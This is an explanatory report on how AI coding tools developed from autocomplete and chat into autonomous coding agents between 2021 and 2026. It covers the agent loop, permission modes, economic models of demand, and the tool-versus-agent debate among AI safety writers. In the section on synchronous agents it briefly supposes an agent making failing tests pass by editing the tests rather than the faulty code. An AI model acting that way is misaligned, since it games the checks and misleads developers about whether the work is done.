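# From code autocomplete to autonomous coding agents, 2021 to 2026

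## The kinds of coding tool and the question about them

AI coding tools use large language models to write or change software. A large language model is a system that has learned to produce text and code from huge amounts of both. GitHub Copilot, which the code-hosting company GitHub released as a preview in June 2021, was the first of these tools to reach many programmers. It suggested the next few words or lines as they typed. By 2026, Copilot and its rivals could also accept a task in plain English, find the relevant files, change them, run the project's tests and return the finished work for someone to review. Programmers call a tool that works this way a coding agent.

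In mid-2025, Lau and Guo examined 58 commercial products and 32 academic prototypes for *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants*. In both groups, autocomplete came first, in 2021–2022, followed by chat in 2023–2024 and a move toward autonomous agents in 2024–2025. "Assistant phase" is a convenient name for the period from mid-2021 to early 2025, when autocomplete and chat were the main AI coding products.

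It is unclear how the assistant phase affected demand for agents. Developers who already had a useful assistant may have felt little need for anything more, which would have delayed agents. Or assistants may have built up the users, tooling and revenue that agents grew from. Assistants may also have made little difference, because no earlier model could complete a task on its own.

This report often uses a few terms from ordinary software work. A code editor is the program in which developers write and check code, and the fuller versions are called integrated development environments, or IDEs. A repository holds a project's files together with their history. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer records in that history with a short description and can later reverse. A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into the project's main version, which other developers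 can inspect first. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, uses the terms in this way. A test is a short piece of code that checks whether other code does what it should.

Suppose a website's login code, in the file auth.ts, should admit a visitor only if the password is correct and the account is active. The developer has typed "or" instead of "and", so either condition alone is enough, and three of the project's tests fail. Any of the tools below can produce the fix, which is to change that one operator. They differ in how much the developer still has to do to get the tests to pass.

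### Inline completion

Suppose the developer has found the faulty line and starts to retype it. The editor sends the text around the cursor to a model and shows the reply as dimmed "ghost text" ahead of the cursor. The developer can press Tab to accept the suggestion, press Escape to dismiss it, or keep typing, according to *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, Microsoft's guide to the feature in its code editor.

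Much of the engineering is in choosing what text to give the model. GitHub (2023) described how its software picked snippets from the current file and others open in the editor, ranked them and assembled them into a prompt, the text sent to the model. Models fast enough for code completion could take about 6,000 characters, or roughly 150 lines of code. The first version of Copilot used only the current file. Searching the other open files raised users' acceptance of suggestions by 5% in relative terms, and giving the model the code after the cursor as well as before it raised acceptance by 10%. These figures come from GitHub's own trials, and the suggestions users accepted were not necessarily correct.

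This process doesn't run the tests. If the test file is open, some of its lines may reach the prompt, but the three failure messages won't. The developer chooses where to work and what to do next, reads each suggestion, and finds out afterwards whether the code works. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which developers spent 22% of their time evaluating Copilot's suggestions and 14% writing new code.

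Inline completion has also become more capable since 2021. Copilot now offers "next edit suggestions", which use the developer's recent changes to propose another change elsewhere in the file. In one of Microsoft's examples, which is almost identical to the login bug, a comparison uses the "or" operator where it needs "and". So a current completion tool might fix auth.ts unprompted, provided the developer is editing the file.

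### Chat

With a chat assistant, the developer pastes in the login function and the failure messages, asks what is wrong, and gets back an explanation and a corrected function. She doesn't need to have found the faulty line herself. She still has to put the correction into the project, which means copying and pasting if the chatbot is in a web browser, as Lau and Guo note. Then she runs the tests. If one still fails, she copies the new message into the conversation and asks again.

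Demirer and colleagues date the move of chat into the editor to September 2023, when Copilot and Cursor, a code editor designed around AI, added chat with direct access to the project's code. Developers then switched between windows less, but they still chose each question, applied the answer and checked it.

Part of her work in such a session is clerical. She copies error messages from the terminal (the window where developers type commands) to the model, and code from the model to the project. Lau and Guo describe a design between chat and agents, "self-correction", in which the tool applies a change, runs the code and passes any error back to the model for another try. The move from chat to agents was therefore gradual.

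### The agent loop

Robbes and colleagues define a coding agent as a language model that works toward a set goal by using tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary functions, such as those that read a file, edit a file or run a command. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, supplies the tools, assembles the context and enforces permissions. The following session shows the loop applied to the login bug. It is adapted from *How the agent loop works*, in Anthropic's documentation for its agent, Claude Code.

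1. The developer types a prompt: "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The harness adds standing instructions, a list of available tools and any earlier conversation, and sends all of it to the model.
2. The model replies with a tool call. A language model can only produce text, so the call is itself text in a fixed format, here a request to run the command `npm test`.
3. The harness compares the call with its permission rules. It may go ahead, refuse, or ask the developer. After a refusal the model receives a rejection message in place of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.
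4. The harness runs the command, adds the output (three failures) to the text the model has already received, and queries the model again. On this second pass the model requests the contents of auth.ts and of its test file. On the third it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, and all three pass.
5. The model replies with a message and no tool call. That ends the loop, and control returns to the developer.

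*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's family of coding agents. Bolin is an engineer at OpenAI.

The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, and nothing outside the model has to confirm that the job is done. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the stop criterion as Claude's own judgement that it has completed the task or needs more context. The passing tests support that judgement for auth.ts, but a project with few or no tests provides much less evidence. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents has no default cap on turns or spending, though developers can set one. A cap of two turns would have ended the session above before the edit.

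The text sent to the model also grows with every pass. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, and so use up the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. Codex deals with this by replacing a long history with a shorter one. The 6,000 characters available to Copilot's completion models in 2023 would hardly have held two source files and a test report. Lau and Guo report that the model behind the first ChatGPT, in late 2022, had a window of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), while by 2025 Google's Gemini accepted up to 2 million. The loop is simple enough that a programmer could have written one years earlier, but it is much less clear that a 2022 model could have finished the auth.ts session.

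### Synchronous and background agents

A synchronous agent runs this loop while the developer watches. It runs either in the editor, as Copilot's "agent mode" does, or in the terminal, as a command-line agent. The model's output determines each next step. The developer can stop or redirect the work, and reviews the changed files at the end. If the model tried to remove the three failures by changing the tests instead of the login code, the developer could stop the edit before it was made.

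How often the developer has to approve something depends on the settings. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a manual mode, in which the agent asks before every file edit and command, and an "accept edits" mode, in which it asks less often. It also lists an automatic mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the developer. In recent versions, sessions in the terminal and in Microsoft's editor start in automatic mode. A developer may therefore approve almost nothing, but the agent is still synchronous because she is there and can intervene.

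A background agent runs the loop without her. She describes the login bug in an issue (an entry in the project's task list) and assigns it to the agent as she would to a colleague. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent gets a temporary cloud environment, where it explores the code, makes changes on a branch (a separate copy of the project's code) and runs the tests. It can then open a pull request. GitHub limits each session to 59 minutes and each task to one pull request.

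She may be asleep or in a meeting while this happens. The model's output determines every step, and she checks the work at the end, when she reads the finished proposal and merges it, rejects it or asks for changes. An update in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) limited the agent to acting on comments that mention @copilot and come from someone with write access to the repository. Reviewing a fix to one operator takes seconds, but reviewing a change across forty files may be most of the human work that remains.

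Demirer and colleagues distinguish the tools by the stages of work they reach. Autocomplete helps only with writing code. Synchronous agents generate code across whole files and give some help with commits and pull requests. Background agents also produce the commits and pull requests. In this scheme, none of the three takes part in releases, the packaged versions sent to users.

### One product, several modes

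None of these categories corresponds neatly to a brand. Lau and Guo found autocomplete, chat and agents in each of Copilot, Cursor and the editor Windsurf. Microsoft's *Build with AI in VS Code* describes a single editor with suggestions during typing, an agent beside the code and delegated agent sessions. GitHub uses the Copilot name for both a synchronous agent mode and an asynchronous coding agent. Bolin explains that the same harness runs Codex in the terminal, in the cloud and in an editor extension. Demirer and colleagues concede that the line between synchronous and background use is increasingly blurred, since a developer can work through small steps with Claude Code or Codex and later hand either of them a whole task.

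This makes the history hard to measure. "Copilot user" can mean someone who pressed Tab to accept a suggestion in 2022 or someone who assigns issues to an agent in 2026. Robbes and colleagues note that completion leaves no explicit trace in a repository, whereas agents often leave configuration files or a line naming them as co-author of a commit (users can switch such lines off). Researchers can therefore tell from public repositories roughly when agents arrived, but not whether the people who adopted them had spent the previous three years using autocomplete. They need a vendor's records for that, which is why Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub data with internal Microsoft data.

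### Three hypotheses

The substitution hypothesis holds that good assistants reduced or delayed demand for agents by meeting part of the same need. The developer with the login bug fixes it in two minutes with chat and doesn't look for anything else. The foundation hypothesis holds that assistants created the users, habits, tooling, data or revenue from which agents grew. The model-driven hypothesis holds that agents arrived when models became able to do the work, and would have arrived at about the same time without earlier assistants. The three hypotheses lead to different expectations on four points.

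| | Substitution | Foundation | Model-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts agents first? | Developers with no assistant, or a poor one | Assistant users, often through a product they already have | Developers whose work the new models can do, whatever they used before |
| Do adoption dates follow model releases? | With a delay, longer where assistants were good | In part; they also follow the arrival of agents in products with many users | Closely, and at about the same time in old products and new ones |
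| Do agents reuse the assistants' parts? | No clear prediction | Yes, and they depend on them | Perhaps, but agents built from scratch do as well |
| Do assistant users gain less from agents? | Yes | No, and they may gain more | No particular difference |

All of these tests are confounded, because some developers try every new tool early. The first users of agents will therefore tend to be people who already had Copilot, even if Copilot taught them nothing useful. A fair comparison needs developers who are equally keen to try new tools but differ in their access to assistants, for instance because one employer paid for Copilot and another banned it.

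Timing has a similar problem, since a company may release a new model and an improved harness in the same month. Robbes and colleagues call the model the biggest contributor to an agent's performance and point to progress in tool use and reasoning over long sequences, but they offer this as background and did not measure it. Demirer and colleagues find that the effects on developers' output track major model launches. This is evidence about how much the tools help people who have adopted them, which is related to when people adopt them but is not the same thing.

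Judging from the mechanics alone, agents seem to reuse some parts of the older tools more than others. Completion needed elaborate software to choose a few thousand characters of context in advance. An agent can accept context that the editor has prepared, but it can also fetch what it needs, as in the second pass of the auth.ts session. Agents can therefore partly do without the most specialised piece of the older technology. The editor, the chat panel and the customer's account are more clearly reused. Even there, reuse shows only that the parts were convenient, and agents might have arrived just as soon without them.

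If assistant users gained less from agents, that would fit the substitution hypothesis, because chat or completion had already done some of the work. It would not show that anyone delayed trying an agent.

Lau and Guo found that academic prototypes went through the same three stages as the commercial products, even though university researchers had no subscribers to please or customer base to build on. This is early support for the model-driven hypothesis, but it is slight because the researchers could see and borrow from the commercial products.

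More than one hypothesis may be partly right. For example, revenue from Copilot could have funded the development of agents in the same year that people satisfied with Copilot ignored them.

### Two claims about substitution

People who say that one kind of tool "replaced" another may mean either that assistants reduced demand for agents during the assistant phase or that, once agents worked well, they displaced assistants. Evidence of displacement is fairly easy to imagine, such as fewer accepted completions or cancelled chat subscriptions. Evidence that assistants reduced demand for agents is much harder to find, because it concerns purchases that people did not make.

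Suppose a developer used autocomplete all day in 2023 and in 2026 assigns bugs like the one in auth.ts to a background agent. She has replaced one tool with the other, so the two now compete for the same work. But if no agent on sale in 2023 could have fixed the bug reliably, her satisfaction with autocomplete took no customer away from agents that year. Her switch does make the substitution hypothesis somewhat more plausible, since an assistant that did none of an agent's work could hardly have satisfied the need for one. The hypothesis requires that overlap, but the overlap falls well short of proving it.

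Developers often use both completion and agents. Microsoft tells users that inline suggestions are not "a choice that locks you out of other approaches", and Demirer and colleagues report cumulative effects because developers adopt the newer tools alongside the older ones. But using both today doesn't rule out an earlier delay, since a developer may have waited a year to try an agent because completion seemed good enough. Testing for this would require comparing her with a similar developer who had no good completion assistant, starting from a date when both could get an agent that worked, to see who adopted one first.

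## Theoretical arguments on whether useful tools reduce demand for agents

Two products are substitutes when a cheaper or better version of one reduces demand for the other, and complements when it increases that demand. Cheaper tea tends to reduce coffee sales, for example, while cheaper printers tend to increase ink sales. Economists usually measure this with the cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in demand for one product divided by the percentage change in the price of the other. If the price of an autocomplete subscription halved and sales of coding agents then fell by 10%, the elasticity would be −10% divided by −50%, or 0.2, which is positive, so the two would be substitutes. If agent sales rose by 10% instead, the elasticity would be −0.2, and the two would be complements. A better autocomplete at the same price should shift demand for agents in the same direction as a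 cheaper one.

Under the substitution hypothesis, better assistants reduce demand for agents. Under the foundation hypothesis they increase it, and under the model-driven hypothesis they have almost no effect. The effect may also change over time. A developer who gets a better chat assistant in March may have less use for an agent in April, but the vendor may use the money and experience it gains from chat users to build a much better agent a year later.

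### Karnofsky's case for tools

Writers on AI safety were arguing about tools and agents nine years before Copilot appeared. They were mainly worried about catastrophe, but they had to guess which kind of system people would build, so some of their arguments are about demand.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend donating to the institute, which worked on the risks of very advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

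Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then reports that action to the user, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. He thought programmers could separate choosing an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, and that people should therefore expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

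A chat assistant fits this description well, since it works out a corrected login function and displays it. The same separation exists inside a coding agent, where the model requests an action and the harness carries it out. A coding agent that needs approval for every step is close to Karnofsky's tool, while one in automatic mode is much closer to his agent, although it need not be maximising any single measure. The separation makes it easy to restrict a system, but also easy to remove the restrictions. A developer who has approved the last two hundred edits without changing any has an obvious reason to turn approvals off.

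Karnofsky's tool also works from a fixed set of data, or adds to it through a few simple actions that people have judged safe in advance. A coding agent gets new data from every command it runs, whereas a chat user would have to supply that data by hand. Karnofsky accepted that people could let a tool collect data more freely by dropping particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. In programming, that might mean letting the tool run tests without asking. This describes a gradual route from a chat assistant to something very like an agent, though he didn't offer it as a forecast.

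Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that this would be reckless, and that security measures should stop anyone from launching an unsafe agent. This may be good advice, but it gives no reason to expect a company to turn down a coding agent that saved it money.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, defended its position in a reply the same year. The strongest objection about demand is that much software already acts without asking anyone. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People mostly notice the software that does ask. Whether a person stays involved depends on whether her advice is worth the time it takes, and for many jobs it isn't.

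Advice can also be hard to check. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but its reason may be a search through billions of positions, which no player can check. A developer reviewing a change across forty files has a milder version of this problem, because she can at least read the code and run the tests. If she approves the change without understanding it, she has spent time on the review without catching any errors. Tools that only advise should therefore stay in use longest where checking is quick, as it is with one line of suggested code.

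### Gwern's case that agents win

Gwern made the economic argument more directly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. People want to be at their destination rather than have good directions to it. By the same reasoning, the developer with the login bug wants three passing tests, and a suggested operator is only a step towards them.

Gwern also argues on economic grounds that a person who approves each action becomes the slowest part of the process. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s] times faster. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, so no improvement to the firm's algorithm can make decisions more than twice as fast.

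The law gives a rough limit for autocomplete. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, developers using Copilot spent 14% of their time writing new code. If a perfect autocomplete had eliminated that time and changed nothing else, they would have worked 1/0.86 times as fast, or about 16% faster. The 22% of their time they spent evaluating suggestions would have remained. An agent that runs the tests itself could reduce some of that work, although the developer then has to evaluate the agent's changes.

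Gwern illustrates the whole progression with "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the human players mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, in his account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Software has no measure of success as clear as a win or loss in chess, and a developer often has to decide what the program should do, so the last stage may be much further off for code than it was for chess.

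He also acknowledged that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and he expected people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". A coding agent that failed at most tasks in 2022 would have been considerably worse than a good autocomplete. The argument is therefore compatible with hardly anyone buying agents for several years and then a rapid change once they worked, as one would expect under the model-driven hypothesis.

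Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to look at next. His short proof is that an agent can always behave as a tool by only communicating, so it should do at least as well. He noted that this assumes the agent can learn when not to act. Speed is a further difficulty for commercial products. Autocomplete has to produce its suggestion before the developer types the line herself, while an agent may take minutes, so Gwern's argument is much stronger for whole tasks than for finishing a half-typed line.

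*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it. Even if that is right, it only concerns whether people prefer agents to tools when both are available, not how soon they try an agent.

### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service does a limited task, and one of the tasks is developing new services. He argued that access to these services would reduce the practical incentive to build AGI agents, meaning autonomous systems with general abilities, but warned that the services could also make such agents easier to build.

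Drexler's services explicitly include agents with stable, bounded abilities, so the first claim is not a prediction that good coding assistants would weaken demand for coding agents. On his account, coding agents are part of the alternative to AGI agents. An agent that accepts one issue, works on it for under an hour and opens one pull request is much closer to his idea of a service than to the open-ended, self-modifying systems he thought people could do without.

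Four years later, he wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that AI services had lowered the value of AGI agents, but that language models might have made general agentic systems easier to achieve than he had expected, and that people would probably develop them. Developing agents can still make sense when their value falls, if their cost falls too. Suppose assistants cut the value of an agent to its users from $100 to $60, and techniques developed for assistants cut the cost of providing it from $120 to $40. A company could now sell the agent at a profit, which was impossible before, even though the agent is worth less to each user.

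*LLMs as a planning overhang* makes a similar point about capability, calling tool-like language models "an accelerant" for the agents that come after them. In coding, a model that writes better code improves the assistant and the agent at the same time, so it is hard to credit the agent's success to the assistant as a product.

Drexler also explained how wide use of one system could speed up development of the next. A thousand machines that pool their experience can gather the same amount of it a thousand times faster than one machine could. Supervision that would be intolerable for a single agent becomes tolerable when every copy learns from it. Vendors of coding assistants could have learned from their users this way, but the lessons would only partly carry over to agents. A record of accepted and rejected suggestions shows which lines developers liked, but contains very little about which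 command to run after a test fails.

More recently, Yoshua Bengio, with "Scientist AI", and Anthony Aguirre, with "Tool AI", have advocated systems that are not agents. A company that strictly followed such advice would sell code completion and chat, and leave developers to apply every change themselves. But arguing that people should choose tools is different from predicting that they will, and there would be little reason to make the argument if nobody wanted agents.

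### How an assistant could reduce demand for an agent

The simplest way a useful tool can reduce demand for agents is by doing part of the job. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. She can give it to an agent and do other work while it runs, but she then has to spend 15 minutes reviewing the result. If the result is no good, she has to do the task herself. An agent that succeeds 25% of the time therefore takes up 15 + 0.75 × 60 = 60 minutes of her time on average, the same as doing the task by hand.

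If she now has a chat assistant that cuts the task to 40 minutes, the agent has to succeed 37.5% of the time for her to break even, since 15 + 0.625 × 40 = 40. She will therefore adopt an agent later than she would have without the assistant. The delay is the time agents take to improve from a 25% success rate to 37.5%, which could be three months or three years. The numbers are invented, but they show how the substitution hypothesis could be true and yet make very little difference if agents improve quickly.

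Budgets could have a similar effect. A manager who has just bought assistants for 500 developers may not want to ask for more money, and the developers have limited time to try new tools. Cost matters less when a vendor adds an agent to a subscription the company already has.

Habits may be the hardest of these to observe. A developer who has spent three years judging suggestions line by line may dislike handing over a whole task, and describing a task clearly is a different skill from recognising a good line of code. She might keep refusing agents well after they had become worth using, and an observer would struggle to distinguish her from a developer who refused them because they had failed on a recent task.

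### How an assistant could increase demand for an agent

Before a company lets any AI tool read its code, someone usually has to check the vendor's contract and security. If the company has already done this for an assistant, an agent from the same vendor is easier to adopt. The difference may be small, though, because permission to read code is much more limited than permission to run commands on the company's machines.

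Using a tool may also build the trust that leads people to let it act. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, a system administrator described turning tools into agents as ordinary practice. The administrator first writes a program that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this without the programs making a mess took long experience and many errors. Gwern describes a less careful version, in which people check a tool's answers less as they use and trust it more.

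This argument requires trust in simpler tools to carry over to agents, however. Autocomplete that predicts the next line well is weak evidence that a related product can edit ten files safely. An assistant that is often wrong may also put people off agents. Someone who spent 2023 correcting a chatbot's invented functions could reasonably have been slower to let an agent edit their code in 2025.

Assistants may also make agents more useful directly. Suppose the developer in the example above can ask the chat assistant to explain the agent's changes, and this cuts her review from 15 minutes to 10. Her break-even point falls from 37.5% back to 25%, because 10 + 0.75 × 40 = 40. The assistant raised the break-even point by speeding up her work without an agent, then lowered it by speeding up her review. The two effects cancel exactly here, but with slightly different numbers either could be larger.

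The remaining possibility is that assistants create new bottlenecks. When code is quicker to write, testing, reviewing and releasing it take up a larger share of the work. Demand may then move to tools that help with those later stages.

### A production model with six layers

Demirer and colleagues model such bottlenecks mathematically. They divide software production into six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Output at each layer above the first depends on the output of the layer below and the effort put into the layer itself. To turn commits into a pull request, for example, somebody has to fit them together and check that they work.

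In the model, AI can help with a layer by augmenting the developer or by partially automating the layer. Augmentation makes each hour of her effort produce more, as autocomplete does for lines of code. Partial automation produces output that a person then reviews, so the usable output is the smaller of what the AI generates and what the reviewer has time to check. If an agent opens 100 pull requests in a week and a developer can review 4 an hour for 5 hours, the team gets only 20 usable pull requests.

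In these terms, autocomplete augments only the first layer, synchronous agents partially automate the first two layers and augment the other two, and background agents at least partially automate all four.

The next question is how much of a gain at one layer reaches the layer above. If the lower layer's output is multiplied by A, and effort at the upper layer stays the same, the upper layer's output is multiplied by

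[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ (theta) is the weight of the lower layer's output. When θ is 0.5, a 1% increase in that output raises the upper layer's output by about 0.5%. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of the lower layer's output can make up for a shortage of effort. Plenty of code can largely make up for too little reviewing when σ is above 1, but not when it is below 1. As σ approaches zero, the scarcer of the two inputs limits the upper layer's output.

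If θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25 at every layer, then ρ = −3. For a tool that doubles the amount of code, A = 2. The expression in brackets is then 0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5 = 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.211, so doubling the code increases the output of files by 21.1%. Replacing 2 with 1.211 in the formula gives the effect on commits, and repeating this step gives the effect on each later layer, up to releases. The last column of the table shows the results of the same method for a tool that doubles the number of pull requests.

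| Layer | Increase after code doubles | Increase after pull requests double |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 100% | – |
| Files | 21.1% | – |
| Commits | 8.6% | – |
| Pull requests | 3.9% | 100% |
| Projects | 1.9% | 21.1% |
| Releases | 0.9% | 8.6% |

When the amount of code doubles, the effect passes through five layers and increases releases by about 0.9%, compared with two layers and about 8.6% when pull requests double. Better autocomplete makes little difference. Even with an unlimited supply of code, the same formula gives only a 1.1% increase in releases, because nobody has more time to assemble and check the code.

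These figures depend heavily on θ. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to their estimates for autocomplete and got a σ of about 0.25 but a θ of about 0.75. With those values, doubling the code adds about 8% to releases and doubling the pull requests adds about 25%. The later entry point still has an advantage, but it is roughly threefold, compared with more than ninefold in the table.

This suggests that autocomplete leaves much of the demand for agents unmet. If a company is paying for finished software, even an excellent autocomplete provides only a small part of what it wants, and a tool that works at later layers can still add a lot. But this inference about demand rests on a model of production. Demirer and colleagues did not model anyone's decision to buy a tool, and they call their production function highly stylised. Their formula also holds effort at the later layers fixed. In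 practice, a developer who saves an hour of typing can spend it on reviewing, so more of autocomplete's benefit would reach releases than the table suggests. Agents also create review work, since someone still has to review the pull requests when an agent doubles their number.

### What σ does not measure

A σ of 0.25 measures how well the output of one layer substitutes for human effort at the next. The low value means only that more code is a poor replacement for reviewing. It isn't evidence that assistants and agents are complements, because it doesn't measure whether having autocomplete makes a customer more or less likely to want an agent.

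Suppose a developer already has the autocomplete that doubles her code, and she adds an agent that doubles her pull requests. With θ at 0.5, the formula implies that the agent raises her releases by 7.7%, compared with 8.6% if she didn't have autocomplete. With the fitted θ of 0.75, the agent raises them by about 18% with autocomplete and about 25% without it. Both tools increase the amount of material that has to get through the same last two layers, so each makes the other somewhat less valuable. By this calculation, autocomplete and agents are mild substitutes, even though code and human effort are strong complements.

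Most of the agent's benefit remains in both cases, which supports the inference about unmet demand, though more weakly at the fitted value. The calculation leaves out budgets, habits and trust, any of which could easily outweigh a difference of this size.

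## The record inside code editors: from inline completion to agent mode

Vendors' release announcements are a check on some of this theory, because the tools' builders often explained in them what they had reused and why they were moving on.

### Completion as an editor add-on

GitHub Copilot started as an extension, an add-on to an editor that developers already used. GitHub opened a limited preview in June 2021. Copilot suggested "whole lines or entire functions" based on the code the developer was working on (GitHub, 2021). The suggestions came from Codex, an OpenAI model related to GPT-3 but with much more public source code in its training data. (OpenAI later gave the same name to its coding agents.) Lau and Guo trace completion by language models back to an earlier product, Tabnine, which used OpenAI's GPT-2 to complete fragments of code in 2019.

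More than 1.2 million developers had used the preview by June 2022, when GitHub (2022) began selling Copilot to individuals for $10 a month. GitHub reported that Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python, in files where developers had switched it on. When it introduced Copilot for Business, GitHub (2022) put the average across all languages at 46%, up from 27% in June. These percentages measure how much of the code came from the model, not how much it contributed to deciding what to change, testing the change and getting it through review.

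AWS (2022), Amazon's cloud division, announced a preview of CodeWhisperer, a rival to Copilot, two days after Copilot's general release. CodeWhisperer also worked inside existing editors. It took context from other files in the same project as well as from the code before the cursor, according to InfoQ's *Amazon Unveils ML-Powered Coding Assistant CodeWhisperer* (2022). AWS made it generally available in April 2023, free for individuals and $19 per user a month for companies (*Amazon CodeWhisperer is now generally available*, 2023).

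Codeium, a startup that had previously managed graphics chips for other companies, released its first beta in October 2022, also as an extension, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies. Cognition's *Codeium Beta Launch*, the launch post now on the website of the agent Devin, lists tedious parts of programming, including boilerplate (repetitive code), searching Stack Overflow for answers and "parsing compiler failures". Autocomplete can help with boilerplate, but reading an error message and acting on it is closer to an agent's job. People selling autocomplete in 2022 therefore already saw some of the need that agents later met.

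Cursor's founders, four classmates at MIT, began that year with autocomplete for mechanical design software, according to Lekhi and Nguyen's company profile, *Cursor* (2025). By the middle of the year they had switched to programming, partly because they thought Copilot, as a plugin, had improved only incrementally. They forked Microsoft's open-source editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), which means they copied its code and built their own editor from it, and they launched Cursor in March 2023. A useful assistant had led them to look for something better, although founders looking for a market are not typical customers.

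### Chat moves into the editor

Also in March 2023, GitHub (2023) called autocomplete "just the starting point" and announced Copilot X, a set of previews that included a chat panel inside the editor. The panel could use the code the developer had typed and any error messages on the screen. Copilot X used OpenAI's GPT-4, a newer and more capable model than Codex. WinBuzzer's *GitHub Launches Public Beta for Copilot Chat AI with OpenAI GPT-4 Support* (2023) reported that all business users got access to a beta of the panel in July. Demirer and colleagues date chat in the editor to September, between the beta and the general release, which GitHub scheduled for December.

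Chat could soon edit files as well. GitHub's *Copilot June 2023 update* (2023) describes a test version in which the editor wrote proposed changes straight into the document and marked the differences, so some edits no longer required copying and pasting from the chat panel.

In November 2023, a month before the planned general release of chat, GitHub's *Universe 2023* (2023) announced a more ambitious tool called Copilot Workspace. A developer would open an issue and receive an editable plan for the change. Workspace would then help her make changes across the repository, build and test the code, and offer a fix if there was an error. GitHub's research team had built it on GPT-4. GitHub said it was moving past autocomplete because developers often write code for only about two hours a day. This resembles the argument about later bottlenecks in the production model above.

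Workspace already had much of a coding agent's loop but gave the developer more chances to step in. So GitHub was developing something like an agent while its autocomplete was popular and its chat assistant was new. Success with assistants doesn't seem to have stopped the company from trying to build one, but this doesn't show whether satisfied customers would have bought the result.

Amazon also broadened its product, and in 2024 it renamed CodeWhisperer as Amazon Q Developer. A manager quoted in ETCentric's *AWS CodeWhisperer Is Rebranded as Part of Amazon Q Suite* said the company wanted a name for "a wider set of use cases" than generating code. Those uses included testing, debugging and converting old Java programs to newer versions.

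### From multi-file editing to agent mode

GitHub announced Copilot Edits in October 2024. Developers selected a set of files and described a change, and Copilot proposed edits across all of them. In February 2025 GitHub announced that Edits was ready for general use and, in the same post, introduced a preview of agent mode. Users reached it from the Edits panel by switching a menu from "Edit" to "Agent".

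The two modes shared a panel and a way of making changes but divided the work differently. The comparison below draws on GitHub's announcement and *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)* (Nikolic, 2025), which the VS Code team published later that month.

| Step | Copilot Edits | Agent mode |
|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant files | Developer selects them | Model searches for them; developer can add more |
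| Propose changes | Model | Model |
| Write changes into files | Fast editing system | The same system, which the model calls as a tool |
| Run commands and tests | Developer | Model proposes a command, developer approves it |
| Respond to an error | Developer asks for another change | Model receives the error and tries again |
| Review or undo changes | Developer | Developer |

GitHub also wrote in its announcement that agent mode was meant to spare developers from copying text from the terminal into chat, which was the clerical work in the login bug session.

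Nikolic advised people to stay with Edits for well-defined tasks, because agent mode was slower and used up a free user's quota faster. His team found that agent mode did best in smaller repositories, while changes across many files in a project as large as VS Code were still difficult. A developer who followed this advice would have used the older tool for much of her work, as the substitution hypothesis predicts, but largely because the agent was slow and sometimes unreliable.

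GitHub showed an early version of its background agent in February 2025. The company began rolling out agent mode to all VS Code users that April (GitHub, 2025). A release a year later was aimed at longer and more complex tasks (GitHub, 2026). Developers could approve all of an agent's actions in advance with one command, and go back to an earlier point in a session to try another approach. Copilot's chat panel had by then become the place to control agents, and Visual Studio Code's *Introduction to agent-first development* calls it "your harness".

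### Cursor from Tab to Cursor 3

Cursor's autocomplete is called Tab. Its first dedicated model dates from March 2024, and a new version in January 2025 could make suggestions more than ten times as long. By early 2025 Cursor also had an agent mode. According to Lekhi and Nguyen, it saved a checkpoint before changing anything, so the developer could return to it.

Cursor released Composer, its own model, in October 2025. In December it added a feature that gives the same task to several agents at once and uses an automated judge to choose the best result. By February 2026, Cursor had twice as many agent users as Tab users, its chief executive wrote in *The third era of AI software development* (Truell, 2026). He also wrote that background agents had produced more than a third of the pull requests that Cursor's own staff merged.

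The company released Cursor 3, whose main interface is for managing agents, in April 2026. In *Meet the new Cursor*, Truell and Asif explained that they had originally forked VS Code to control the interface, and had now built a new one from scratch. A sidebar lists all of a developer's agents, on her own machine or in the cloud, including those she started from her phone or Slack. She can move a session to the cloud before closing her laptop and bring it back later to test the result.

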